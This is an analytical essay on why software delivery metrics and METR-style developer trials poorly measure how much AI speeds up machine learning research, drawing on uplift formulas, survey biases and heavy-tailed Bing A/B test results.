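# Where the software engineering analogy fails for measuring machine learning research productivity

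## How software work is measured and how machine learning research differs

Machine learning research aims to find better ways to build and train AI systems, such as new model designs, new training methods and better data. Frontier AI companies now give much of this work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little human input, and they publish figures on how much the agents speed them up. These figures also matter outside the companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, reports that faster AI progress would leave everyone else less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them.

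Most of these figures are modeled on software engineering measures. Anthropic, for example, counts the code its staff merge, and OpenAI tracks experiments run and tasks completed. Engineers developed such measures for software work, which differs from research in several ways that change what the numbers mean.

### Measuring the delivery of software

A software specification is a statement, fixed before work starts, of what a finished feature must do. If a shop wants customers to be able to pay by bank transfer on its website, the specification would cover which banks are included, what happens when a payment fails, and how fast the page loads. Engineers write the code, run automatic tests to check it against the specification, then merge and release the change, so everyone can tell when the job is finished.

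The best-known measures of this process come from DORA, a research programme on software teams. Its first study, in 2014, used four variables (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*), and there are now five. Three concern throughput, the number of finished units per person or per period: how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. The other two concern instability: the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the share that the team had not planned but made because something broke. Harvey writes in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* that these measures suit any technology, and he includes large language models among his examples. But they measure only how well a team delivers changes, and a laboratory could deliver changes to its training code quickly and reliably without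 any of them improving the model.

Another approach is to time developers on fixed tasks. An experimenter takes a list of real tasks, randomly selects which ones developers may use AI for, and compares how long the two groups of tasks take. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has run trials like this. In February, METR (2026) warned that its newest data were unreliable, mainly because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

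Surveys cost less, but their results depend on whether they ask about speed or value. In early 2026, METR asked technology workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed, according to a summary by ClawdBytes (2026), and 1.4 to 2 times for value. METR had expected a gap because people drift towards less valuable tasks that AI makes easy.

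All these measures rest on five assumptions, which are close enough to true for the bank-transfer feature. First, people know the value of the work beforehand. Someone has judged the feature worth having, so finishing it counts as a gain. Second, units of work are similar enough in value that fifty merged changes mean more than twenty-five. Third, a failed unit is waste, which is why teams try to lower the failure rate. Fourth, labour is the scarce input, so an hour saved is an hour of extra output. Fifth, someone, perhaps a product manager or a customer, has already chosen the right task before measurement starts.

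Software teams sometimes build things that nobody uses, so the assumptions are only approximately true even for software. They are less accurate for research, and the question is by how much.

### One idea through six phases

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, worries that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. To address this, its _Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists the tasks that AI researchers do, following the method of O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. It divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The phases contain more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

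Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the computation a language model needs to process long documents. The model uses attention, which compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Her idea is to use sparse attention, which compares each word with only a selected few. This is a realistic project, since one of the eight AI researchers and engineers Owen (2024) interviewed about their daily work in *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for Epoch AI, had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

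*Decide.* She first has to pick this idea over everything else she could do with the next two months. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed how much planning and the choice of hypotheses matter, although they seemed to spend little dedicated time on either. One called finding the topic "such high leverage", since a dull topic drags down the whole project. Measuring time from when coding begins misses this choice. According to the essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, evidence on whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after someone had it. Meanwhile, she relies on research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments, judging which results to trust and knowing when to stop. Agents do little of this so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts agent use by Epoch AI's phases, reports that high-level planning makes up a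 minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents.

*Design.* Next she turns the idea into an experiment. One of Owen's interviewees described a good experiment as having two distinct possible outcomes that tell rival hypotheses apart. She might train two small models on the same data, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention, and compare their errors. This is a proxy experiment, a small, cheap test meant to predict what would happen at full scale. She can specify the test as exactly as the bank-transfer feature, but she can't specify its result, and even a perfectly executed experiment may be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

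In the build stage, the researcher is doing software engineering. She writes the code and then spends much longer making it run properly. One interviewee estimated that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of coding time. Coding agents help a lot here, but some bugs in research code produce wrong results without an error message, and one interviewee thought that writing the code oneself was part of understanding a new problem. Counting the output is a bigger difficulty. If she builds five variants, a dashboard shows five finished units. Perhaps one of them ends up in a real model and cuts the cost of every later training run, or perhaps none does. The variants differ in value far more than website features usually do.

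Running experiments takes computing power, which other people also want. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month at an AI company. One large training run takes most of the computing power, and several teams divide the rest, called experiment compute, to test ideas. Each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to debug its code, and only the most promising ideas move up to larger tests. Nobody measured this, but the logic is clear enough. If an agent finishes a researcher's code on Monday instead of Thursday, her team does not get a second training run that week as a result. The machines were not idle while she wrote the code herself, because they were running other people's experiments.

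In the analysis stage, a researcher finds that the model with sparse attention does worse. When a website feature fails its tests, the engineer fixes the code, but here either the code or the idea could be wrong. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem about AI agents. If an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure, the architecture may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake. If the researcher can rule out a mistake, she has a negative result, a finding that the idea does not work under stated conditions, and she can drop a whole family of variants. If she can't, she has learned very little. The value of a failure therefore depends on how good the experiment was, but a failure rate treats both cases alike. A surprising result may also require new hypotheses about its cause and new experiments, so one "task" can turn into six.

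A negative result saves other people work only if they hear about it. Owen's interviewees described mostly informal communication within a project, and formal papers were often an afterthought. When other researchers do hear about a negative result, the benefit appears in what they decide to try next, so a count of the original researcher's finished work will not include it.

### Task speedup, researcher uplift and progress multiplier

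When people say "AI makes us four times faster", they often mean one of three quantities, which can differ widely. Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises what one researcher produces. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

Let the researcher work 40 hours a week, 20 on code and 20 on everything else, and let an agent make any given piece of coding four times faster. Her task speedup on coding is 4. (Even this number takes some care to obtain. Knowing how long a task an AI system can complete by itself is not enough, as METR (2026) explained in January; one also needs the hours people spend prompting it, waiting for it and checking its output.)

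Researcher uplift is lower because half of her week has not changed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, defines researcher uplift so that a value of 2 is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar test to a whole company. If the true factor were 4, the company would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having staff who did four hours of work in each hour without them.

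If she repeats her old week exactly, the coding shrinks from 20 hours to 5 and the week from 40 hours to 25, an uplift of 40/25 = 1.6. But she will probably use the spare time. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding reads

output = √(code × everything else).

Under this formula, her best choice is still to spend 20 hours coding. She then produces four times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so her uplift is √4 = 2. The work in her *new* week would have taken 80 + 20 = 100 hours without AI, so timing that week would overstate her uplift as 2.5. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) showed more generally that, under simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the time saving on the old tasks and the time saving on the new ones.

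The uplift of 2 depends on how well extra code can substitute for thinking, planning and interpreting, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If code is only useful in fixed proportion to the other work, the researcher should cut her coding to 8 hours, and her uplift is 1.6. If code can fully replace the other work, she should code all week, and her uplift is 4. The same task speedup can therefore produce an uplift anywhere from 1.6 to 4.

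METR's result also assumes that people know how AI affects each task and spend their hours on the most valuable work. A website team can come close to meeting this assumption. But a researcher who adds ten more variants because they now take little effort doesn't know how valuable they are, and some will be what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy.

The progress multiplier is lower still. Kokotajlo and Lifland define theirs as the number of weeks of research without AI that would match one week with it, when neither side may greatly increase its computing power. One can measure progress in "effective compute", which METR (2025) defines as roughly how many times more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. To estimate the research speedup from labour and compute, Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt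 of Redwood Research, in which the speedup equals the labour factor to the power 0.55 times the compute factor to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, the example's labour factor of 2 gives a speedup of 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

Even that covers only progress from research. AI systems also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which her faster coding doesn't increase. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* assumes that software accounts for two fifths of AI progress. On that assumption, overall progress moves at 0.4 × 1.46 + 0.6, or just under 1.2 times its old speed. The exponents and shares are rough guesses, and other choices would change the later figures considerably. It is harder to dispute that progress speeds up less than coding does. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect very rapid progress, still guess that coding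 about 100 times faster would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by only about 5.

### How much of research is engineering

There is still a good case for using the software measures, based on how researchers spend their time. All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that most positions in AI are "a combination of research and engineering", whatever the job title. Five of the eight expected that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would significantly accelerate AI research, and one of the five estimated that it could automate work that takes up 60% of their own time. The other three thought it would save little time, and one of them put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

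OpenAI similarly describes much of AI research as a "labor-intensive process" of getting an improvement into one of its core models. People have to design the improvement, write tests of model performance, build the infrastructure to try the improvement at scale, catch bugs during training and merge the winning ideas into the main run. A failure at any step can hold up the entire loop. This looks a lot like a production line, where faster and more reliable work at the slow stations raises output. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* concludes that a company can gain a great deal from AI that writes experiment code, watches training runs and checks for bugs, even if that AI has no good research ideas of its own. If ideas are quick to think of and slow to test, the number of sound experiments a team completes is a fair proxy for its progress.

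This argument is strong for the conditions of 2024, when Owen did his interviews, but it relies on counting hours. The interviewees who spent their days debugging also said that choosing what to do, which was quick, was vital to the project. Toner and colleagues separate the engineer's tasks, such as implementing experiments and fixing bugs, from the scientist's tasks, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting unexpected results, and find that AI provides much of its value on the engineering side. As agents take over the engineering, the scientist's tasks make up more of the work left for people. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. So as agents improve, software measures cover less of the work that limits progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026)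 describes a similar gap in existing benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering and largely leave out how people generate and prioritise ideas.

How far the analogy holds is therefore partly an empirical matter, and evidence can tell against each of the five assumptions separately.

| Assumption | Why it works for a website feature | Where research puts it in doubt | Evidence that would count against it |
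|---|---|---|---|
| People know the value of the work beforehand | Someone has already judged the feature worth having | Decide, design | Most ideas that experts thought promising bring no gain |
| Units have roughly similar worth | Fifty changes usually achieve more than twenty-five | Build | A handful of results supply most of the total gain |
| A failed unit is waste | The team withdraws the change and repairs it | Analyze, communicate | Failed experiments change what researchers try next |
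| Labour is the scarce input | An hour saved becomes an hour of extra output | Run | Researchers save many hours and progress hardly moves, because experiments wait for computing power |
| Someone has already chosen the right task | A product manager or customer picked it | Decide | Teams with equal engineering skill and computing power get very different results from different choices of problem |

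## METR's trials of software developers with and without AI

Task speedup should be the easiest of these quantities to measure, since it requires only timing the work and making a fair comparison. METR has tried to measure it twice, with experienced software developers working on their own projects. In the first trial, AI made the developers slower, which almost nobody had predicted. In February, METR warned about the data from the second trial. A trial of research would face the difficulties of both trials and several others.

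### The first trial

Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 developers of large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

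Each developer began by listing real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Those who used AI mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another developer on the project typically reviewed the finished change, and the first developer reported the total time spent, including corrections after the review.

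METR's developers listed their tasks before each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so AI use could not affect what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or merged changes and found gains of 14% to 51%, but AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done. It may write longer code for the same function, or developers may split one change into three. Relative to how long they had expected the tasks to take, METR's developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI, so counting lines would have shown a productivity gain.

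Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a task speedup of about 0.84. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer (their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and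 found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their code, the size of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

Several of these explanations apply only to old, large projects. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing and note that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects. Experimental research code is often closer to a small new project, so even the direction of the result may not hold for research.

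The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, also objects that the trial violates a standard assumption of randomized experiments, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), that the outcome for one unit doesn't depend on the treatment other units get. The assumption nearly holds in a blinded drug trial, where one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. But METR's units were tasks, and the same developer did tasks with and without AI, chose their order after seeing the random assignments, and sometimes worked on several at once. A developer who does all the AI tasks while fresh and leaves the others for the evening will make AI look better than it is.

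Recht also points out that the headline figure therefore depends on a statistical model. The raw gap in average times was 34%, and METR's regression reduced this to 19% because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other estimators and other ways of measuring the outcome, so the finding of a slowdown looks more reliable than the exact figure.

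### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller or younger projects. Together they worked on over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The design was much the same, except that METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate is a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to task speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

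*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) calls these data an unreliable signal, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The lower pay probably also led more developers to decline.

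These gaps bias the estimate downward. Tasks that AI would shorten from 20 hours to two, a tenfold speedup, are the kind that were never randomized. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. Based on conversations with participants, it also thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't tell how much more. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

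Coding agents also made it harder to measure how long each task took, because a developer can start on something else while an agent works. If a developer supervises two agents on two tasks for an hour and logs an hour for each, the data record two hours of work when only one passed, and don't show that the developer's speed doubled.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, says it is unlikely that anyone will ever repeat these measurements, because AI tools are now so widely used.

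### Asking people instead

If people won't work without AI, researchers can still ask them how they think they would have done without it. METR (2026) did this between February and April 2026 with 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median gain in value, given earlier as 1.4 to 2 times, is a range because METR asked about value in three ways. It asked how long respondents would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked about fractions of value, in a question worded to give roughly the same answer as the one about time, but the answers differed by more than METR intended. When METR used the same wording for each year, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected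 2.5 times for March 2027.

There are good reasons to distrust the size of the gains reported in these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. It found public work for only two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains.

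Developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. This gap is the best-known correction for self-reports, but it isn't a reliable one for later reports, including Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. The figure comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools, and METR knows of no other study that collected both beliefs and measured times from the same people, so nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk since. The safer conclusion is that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, even after weeks of using the tools.

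Records of what people did with AI don't rely on memory, but they have their own bias. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers seven technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on their assisted tasks and treats this as a soft upper bound on their real uplift. People who save a factor of 10 in time on the tasks they give to an agent probably don't produce 10 times as much value.

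### What a trial of research would inherit

If METR repeated its first trial with machine learning researchers, the researchers would refuse to work without AI at least as often as software developers have, since those at AI companies are among the heaviest users of AI. The companies would also have to accept slower work on half the tasks for the sake of the experiment. METR has suggested paying participants more and running shorter, more intense trials, and both would help.

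Results from a trial inside a company would be harder to publish than results from a trial with open-source developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on close access to the company instead of a trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A company could redact a trial's results for the same reason.

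The measured speedup also depends on which task list the trial uses, as with the researcher's old and new weeks, and the difference between lists grows as AI gets faster. METR gives the example of an engineer who splits the day evenly between documents, which AI doesn't speed up, and code changes. If AI makes code changes twice as fast, the speedup is 33% on tasks chosen before AI and 50% on tasks chosen with AI available. If AI makes them five times as fast, the speedups are 67% and 200%. METR suspects that the lists in its own trials were somewhere between these two kinds.

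These problems make a trial expensive and its result imprecise. They would be just as bad in a trial of accountants, and they don't show that timing tasks is the wrong method.

### What research adds

The first problem particular to research is the length of its projects. In the first trial, each developer did about 15 tasks, averaging two hours. Fifteen two-month projects like the one on sparse attention would take a researcher two and a half years, and the AI systems would change several times in that period. METR's developers avoided this problem by splitting up long tasks. A researcher can also split a project into jobs like writing one variant or fixing one crash, but these are the engineering parts, so the trial would measure how much AI helps with building and leave out the choice of what to build.

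Even the list of parts isn't available in advance. METR calculates uplift by adding up the time for a list of tasks without AI and dividing it by the time for the same list with AI:

uplift = Σ (time for task *j* without AI × *xⱼ*) / Σ (time for task *j* with AI × *xⱼ*),

where *xⱼ* is how much of task *j* the list contains. The same *x* has to appear above and below the line. In research, the next task depends on the result of the last one, and AI can change that result.

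Suppose the researcher has an AI agent that finds a subtle bug on her second day. Her small test then shows that sparse attention works, and she spends two months scaling it up. Without the agent, she misses the bug, the test fails, and she drops the idea after a week. Measured by project time, AI appears to have made her more than eight times slower, even though she found something useful only when she had the agent.

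One could instead assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI for months, and compare what they produce. This removes the need for a common task list. METR has considered this design for software and points out that it makes people more likely to refuse to work without AI and gives less statistical power, because each person supplies one comparison instead of 15. Recht's objection also applies in another form, because researchers talk to each other. If someone in the AI group uses AI to learn that an idea fails and tells a colleague in the other group, the colleague may save weeks. The measured benefit of AI then shrinks because AI has helped both groups.

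Timing a task also requires a way to tell when it is finished. The open-source projects had strict reviewers, so Becker and colleagues could count a task as done once the developer had dealt with the reviewer's comments. But a researcher who gives up on sparse attention after three weeks may have shown good judgment or quit too early. Knowing when to stop is part of research taste, which is among the things the trial should measure. A trial that measures only time would show a speedup if AI led people to stop sooner with weaker evidence, and a slowdown if it led them to try ten more variants, whether or not the variants were worth trying.

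The most fundamental difficulty is that hours are a poor measure of research value. Halving the time spent on an idea that could never work is a small gain compared with finding a better idea. The trial would have to score the results themselves, and those scores may come late. In a note on measuring how well agents optimize, METR observes that developers may not know how well a new training method performs on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing power. It adds that returns to effort are much harder to estimate where progress comes from occasional breakthroughs after months of work.

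### A trial with one fixed task

METR's latest experiment avoids most of these problems by choosing the research task and giving it to every participant. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose.) Participants had eight hours of active working time and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

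No participant had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. Participants could not withhold tasks, they all had the same limit, and METR had decided beforehand to score their scripts on speed. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* calls for cheap experiments of this kind on people working with AI, including a comparison with people working without it.

Because the comparison group used an older model, the figure of 1.8 is the advantage of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. The uplift over no AI would be 1.8 multiplied by the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot didn't measure. Eight hours is also short for research. A bigger limitation is that such a trial suits only some kinds of problem. For its work on agents, METR looks for problems with a clear measure of success, regular progress and results that are easy to check. It warns that each requirement narrows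 the range of problems and may make agents look more useful than they are. Speeding up a script has a clear measure of success and is easy to check. It is real research work at AI companies, but someone has already decided that a faster script is worth having, just as someone had decided that customers should be able to pay by bank transfer. The pilot is good evidence about this part of research, but provides little evidence about projects whose goals may turn out to be mistaken.

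### What an average can hide

All these results are averages, and an average speedup can miss a small group whose gains matter most. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, five of whom produce half of everything valuable. If AI doubles the output of those five and does nothing for the rest, the average researcher's uplift is only 1.05, but the company's output rises by 50%. If AI instead doubles the output of the other 95 and does nothing for the top five, the average uplift is 1.95, but the company's output rises by the same 50%.

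METR's second trial contains some signs that the effect of AI differs between people and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and finds estimates from 5% to 25% for different subsets of developers and tasks. Its estimate is 20% under assumptions chosen to favor high speedups, which it uses to test whether selection might be hiding a larger effect. That is still modest, but METR says its data probably lack the most active adopters of AI, for whom a large effect is most plausible. Using agents well may also be a skill, and AI companies employ many people who have practiced it.

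None of this shows that the most valuable researchers gain the most. If their advantage lies in choosing problems, an agent that writes code may help them least. A trial could test this by comparing subgroups, but Becker and colleagues caution that theirs, with 16 developers, was too small to support firm conclusions from such comparisons. A random sample of 16 people from the imaginary company would include none of the top five about 40% of the time.

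## Bing's online experiments and the rarity of valuable ideas

In the imaginary company above, five researchers out of 100 produced half of everything valuable. Some of the best real data on such lopsided payoffs come from ordinary software. For years Microsoft has tested changes to its Bing search engine with A/B tests, in which one random group of users gets the changed version, another gets the old one, and the company compares their behavior. The difference is an estimate of what the change is worth. Microsoft's results contradict two of the assumptions behind software measures: that people know the value of work beforehand, and that finished units have similar value.

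### How few ideas work

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they targeted, a third made no clear difference, and a third made the metric worse. Each idea had already passed internal review, and a team had built it. Teams are more likely to test ideas they doubt, which lowers the success rate somewhat. But Amazon commonly tests every new feature, and fewer than half succeed there too.

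Other published success rates are lower still. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) list rates of 15% for Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search, though they warn that companies count successes differently.

People at Microsoft were also bad at predicting which ideas would succeed. The team that ran the experiments once offered a polo shirt to anyone who could guess the results of six out of eight past tests, with three possible answers for each. More than 200 people replied and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, fewer than the 2.7 expected from random guessing.

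Suppose a team builds ten features, releases them quickly and breaks nothing. The team would score highly on DORA's five delivery measures. But if a third of the features help, a third do nothing and a third do harm, the ten together are worth fairly little. A second team that works at the same pace, but tests its ten features and keeps only the three or four good ones, gets far more out of the same engineering. It does so by finding out what each feature is worth, which those measures don't cover. Dmitriev (2016), in slides on Microsoft's experiments, describes two ways of developing software: one goes from specification to development, testing and release, and the other builds something, measures it and learns from the result. The bank-transfer feature fits the first way, while machine learning research and much of the work at large internet companies fit the second.

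### The tail at Bing

A success rate doesn't measure how much the successes are worth. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines their value at Bing, and an earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), describes the data in detail. The draft covers 1,466 experiments, which lasted 11 days on average and involved about 19 million users each. Its main measure is the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

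Most changes had almost no effect, and the middle half of the measured effects spanned just 0.036%. The best change raised search success by 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen if effects followed a bell curve. Practitioners value a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the study, which found that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

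Some of this spread is noise, and software faults can produce large false effects. Azevedo and colleagues therefore removed suspect experiments and fitted a model that separates true effects from noise. In the model, the chance that a true effect exceeds a large size *x* falls in proportion to x^(−a), where *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. For search success they estimate *a* at 1.15, so effects above twice a given large size are only about 2.2 times rarer than effects above that size.

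For three other short-term measures of user experience, the estimate ranges from 0.84 to 1.32, but for two measures of long-run engagement it is about 4, a much thinner tail. Those two estimates are less informative because changes in long-run engagement are hard to detect. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also mentions reports of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. Still, the 2018 draft warns against extrapolating from Bing to smaller or newer products, let alone to other fields.

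### What a heavy tail does to averages

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. Its smallest payoff is *m*, and the chance that a project pays more than *x* is (m/x)^a. If *a* is above 1, the average payoff is am/(a − 1). The best fraction *p* of projects starts at a payoff of m × p^(−1/a). Adding up all the value above that point and dividing by the total gives

share of value held by the top *p* = p^(1 − 1/a).

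With *a* = 1.5, the top 1% of projects hold 0.01^(1/3) of the value, or about 22%.

| Tail exponent *a* | Value held by the top 1% | Value held by the top 10% | Projects needed to halve the error of an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 8 times as many |
| 1.15 | 55% | 74% | About 200 times as many |

For Bing's exponent of 1.15, the formula gives the top 2% a 60% share, somewhat less than the 74.8% in the historical data. An exact match would be surprising, because the Pareto distribution allows only positive payoffs and Bing's changes can do harm.

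The last column matters most for measurement. The error of an average normally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of cases, so four times as much data halves it. When *a* lies between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^−(1 − 1/a).

Suppose a research team finishes 20 projects a quarter, with *a* = 1.5 and a smallest payoff of 1. The true average payoff is 3. In 82% of quarters, none of the 20 projects has a payoff in the top 1%, and the expected average is about 2.4. In the other 18%, at least one does, and the expected average is about 5.8. If the team happens to adopt a new coding agent just before one of these better quarters, the agent will seem to have more than doubled the team's output. If the team adopts it just after one, the agent will seem to have reduced output, even though it caused neither change. The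 team would need years of data to detect a real improvement of 20% or 30%.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

Bing has a limited number of users to experiment on, much as an AI company has limited compute for experiments. It therefore has to choose between testing a few ideas thoroughly and testing many ideas roughly.

In the model from Azevedo and colleagues, a firm divides *N* users among *I* ideas. A test on *n* users returns the idea's true effect, δ, plus random noise with standard deviation σ/√*n*. The firm combines this result with what it knows about ideas in general, and adopts the idea if the expected effect is positive. Let *f*(*n*) be the expected gain from testing one idea on *n* users. If every idea gets an equal share of users, the total gain is *I* × *f*(*N*/*I*), so the best number of ideas to test depends on how quickly *f* grows with *n*.

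Azevedo and colleagues give a short argument for the answer. Suppose the firm adopts only ideas whose results stand well clear of the noise. It will then catch nearly every idea with a true effect above, say, 7σ/√n. With a power-law tail, those ideas have a total value of

f(n) ∝ ∫ δ × δ^−(a+1) dδ, from 7σ/√n to infinity, ∝ n^((a−1)/2).

If *a* is above 3, the exponent (a − 1)/2 is above 1, and doubling the users in a small test more than doubles its value. Most of the value lies in modest improvements that a small test can't distinguish from noise, so a firm with few users should divide them among only a few ideas. If *a* is below 3, doubling the users less than doubles the value. Most of the value lies in a few huge effects that even a rough test will reveal, so the firm should test every idea it has.

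Bing's exponent of 1.15 is far below 3, so under the formula f(n) grows only as n^0.075. A test on one million users then has 80% of the value of a test on 20 million, or 75% under the full model. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing 20% more ideas on the same number of users would raise Bing's total gain by about 18%. Bing probably has the extra ideas already. In some parts of Bing, about 20% of ideas fail a screening before they reach users, and the screening seems to predict little about how users will respond.

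Running many small tests has a cost, which Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer work out with Bayes' rule. Let *s* be the share of ideas that truly work and *w* the chance that a test detects a working idea. A useless idea passes the usual test of statistical significance by luck 2.5% of the time. The share of apparent successes that are false is then

0.025(1 − s) / [0.025(1 − s) + ws].

If 10% of ideas work and the test detects 80% of them, 22% of the apparent successes are false. If the test is so small that it detects only 20% of them, 53% are false, and the test also exaggerates the gains from the ideas that do work. The problem is worse for breakthroughs because they are rarer. Kohavi estimates in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that perhaps one in 500 experiments at Bing produces one. At that rate, only about 3% of significant results would be real.

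The two analyses are compatible because the firm in Azevedo and colleagues' model requires a larger measured effect when the test is smaller. But a company that ran many more tests without raising its standards would adopt many useless changes. A laboratory whose agents run ten times as many quick experiments faces the same risk, and its count of "successful experiments" would rise as it adopted useless changes.

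### When AI speeds up only the ordinary projects

Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 projects a year, all of the same length, with payoffs that follow a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.5. The ten most valuable projects account for 46% of the total value. Suppose also that AI doubles the speed of the other 90 but does not speed up those ten, perhaps because they depend on long training runs or on a decision that nobody can hurry.

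If separate teams do the two kinds of project, the laboratory now finishes 180 ordinary projects and ten valuable ones. The number of finished projects rises by 90%, while total value rises by 54% (0.54 × 2 + 0.46 = 1.54). With Bing's exponent of 1.15, the best ten would account for 74% of the value, and the total would rise by only 26%. A 90% rise on the laboratory's dashboard could therefore accompany either a large gain in value or a modest one.

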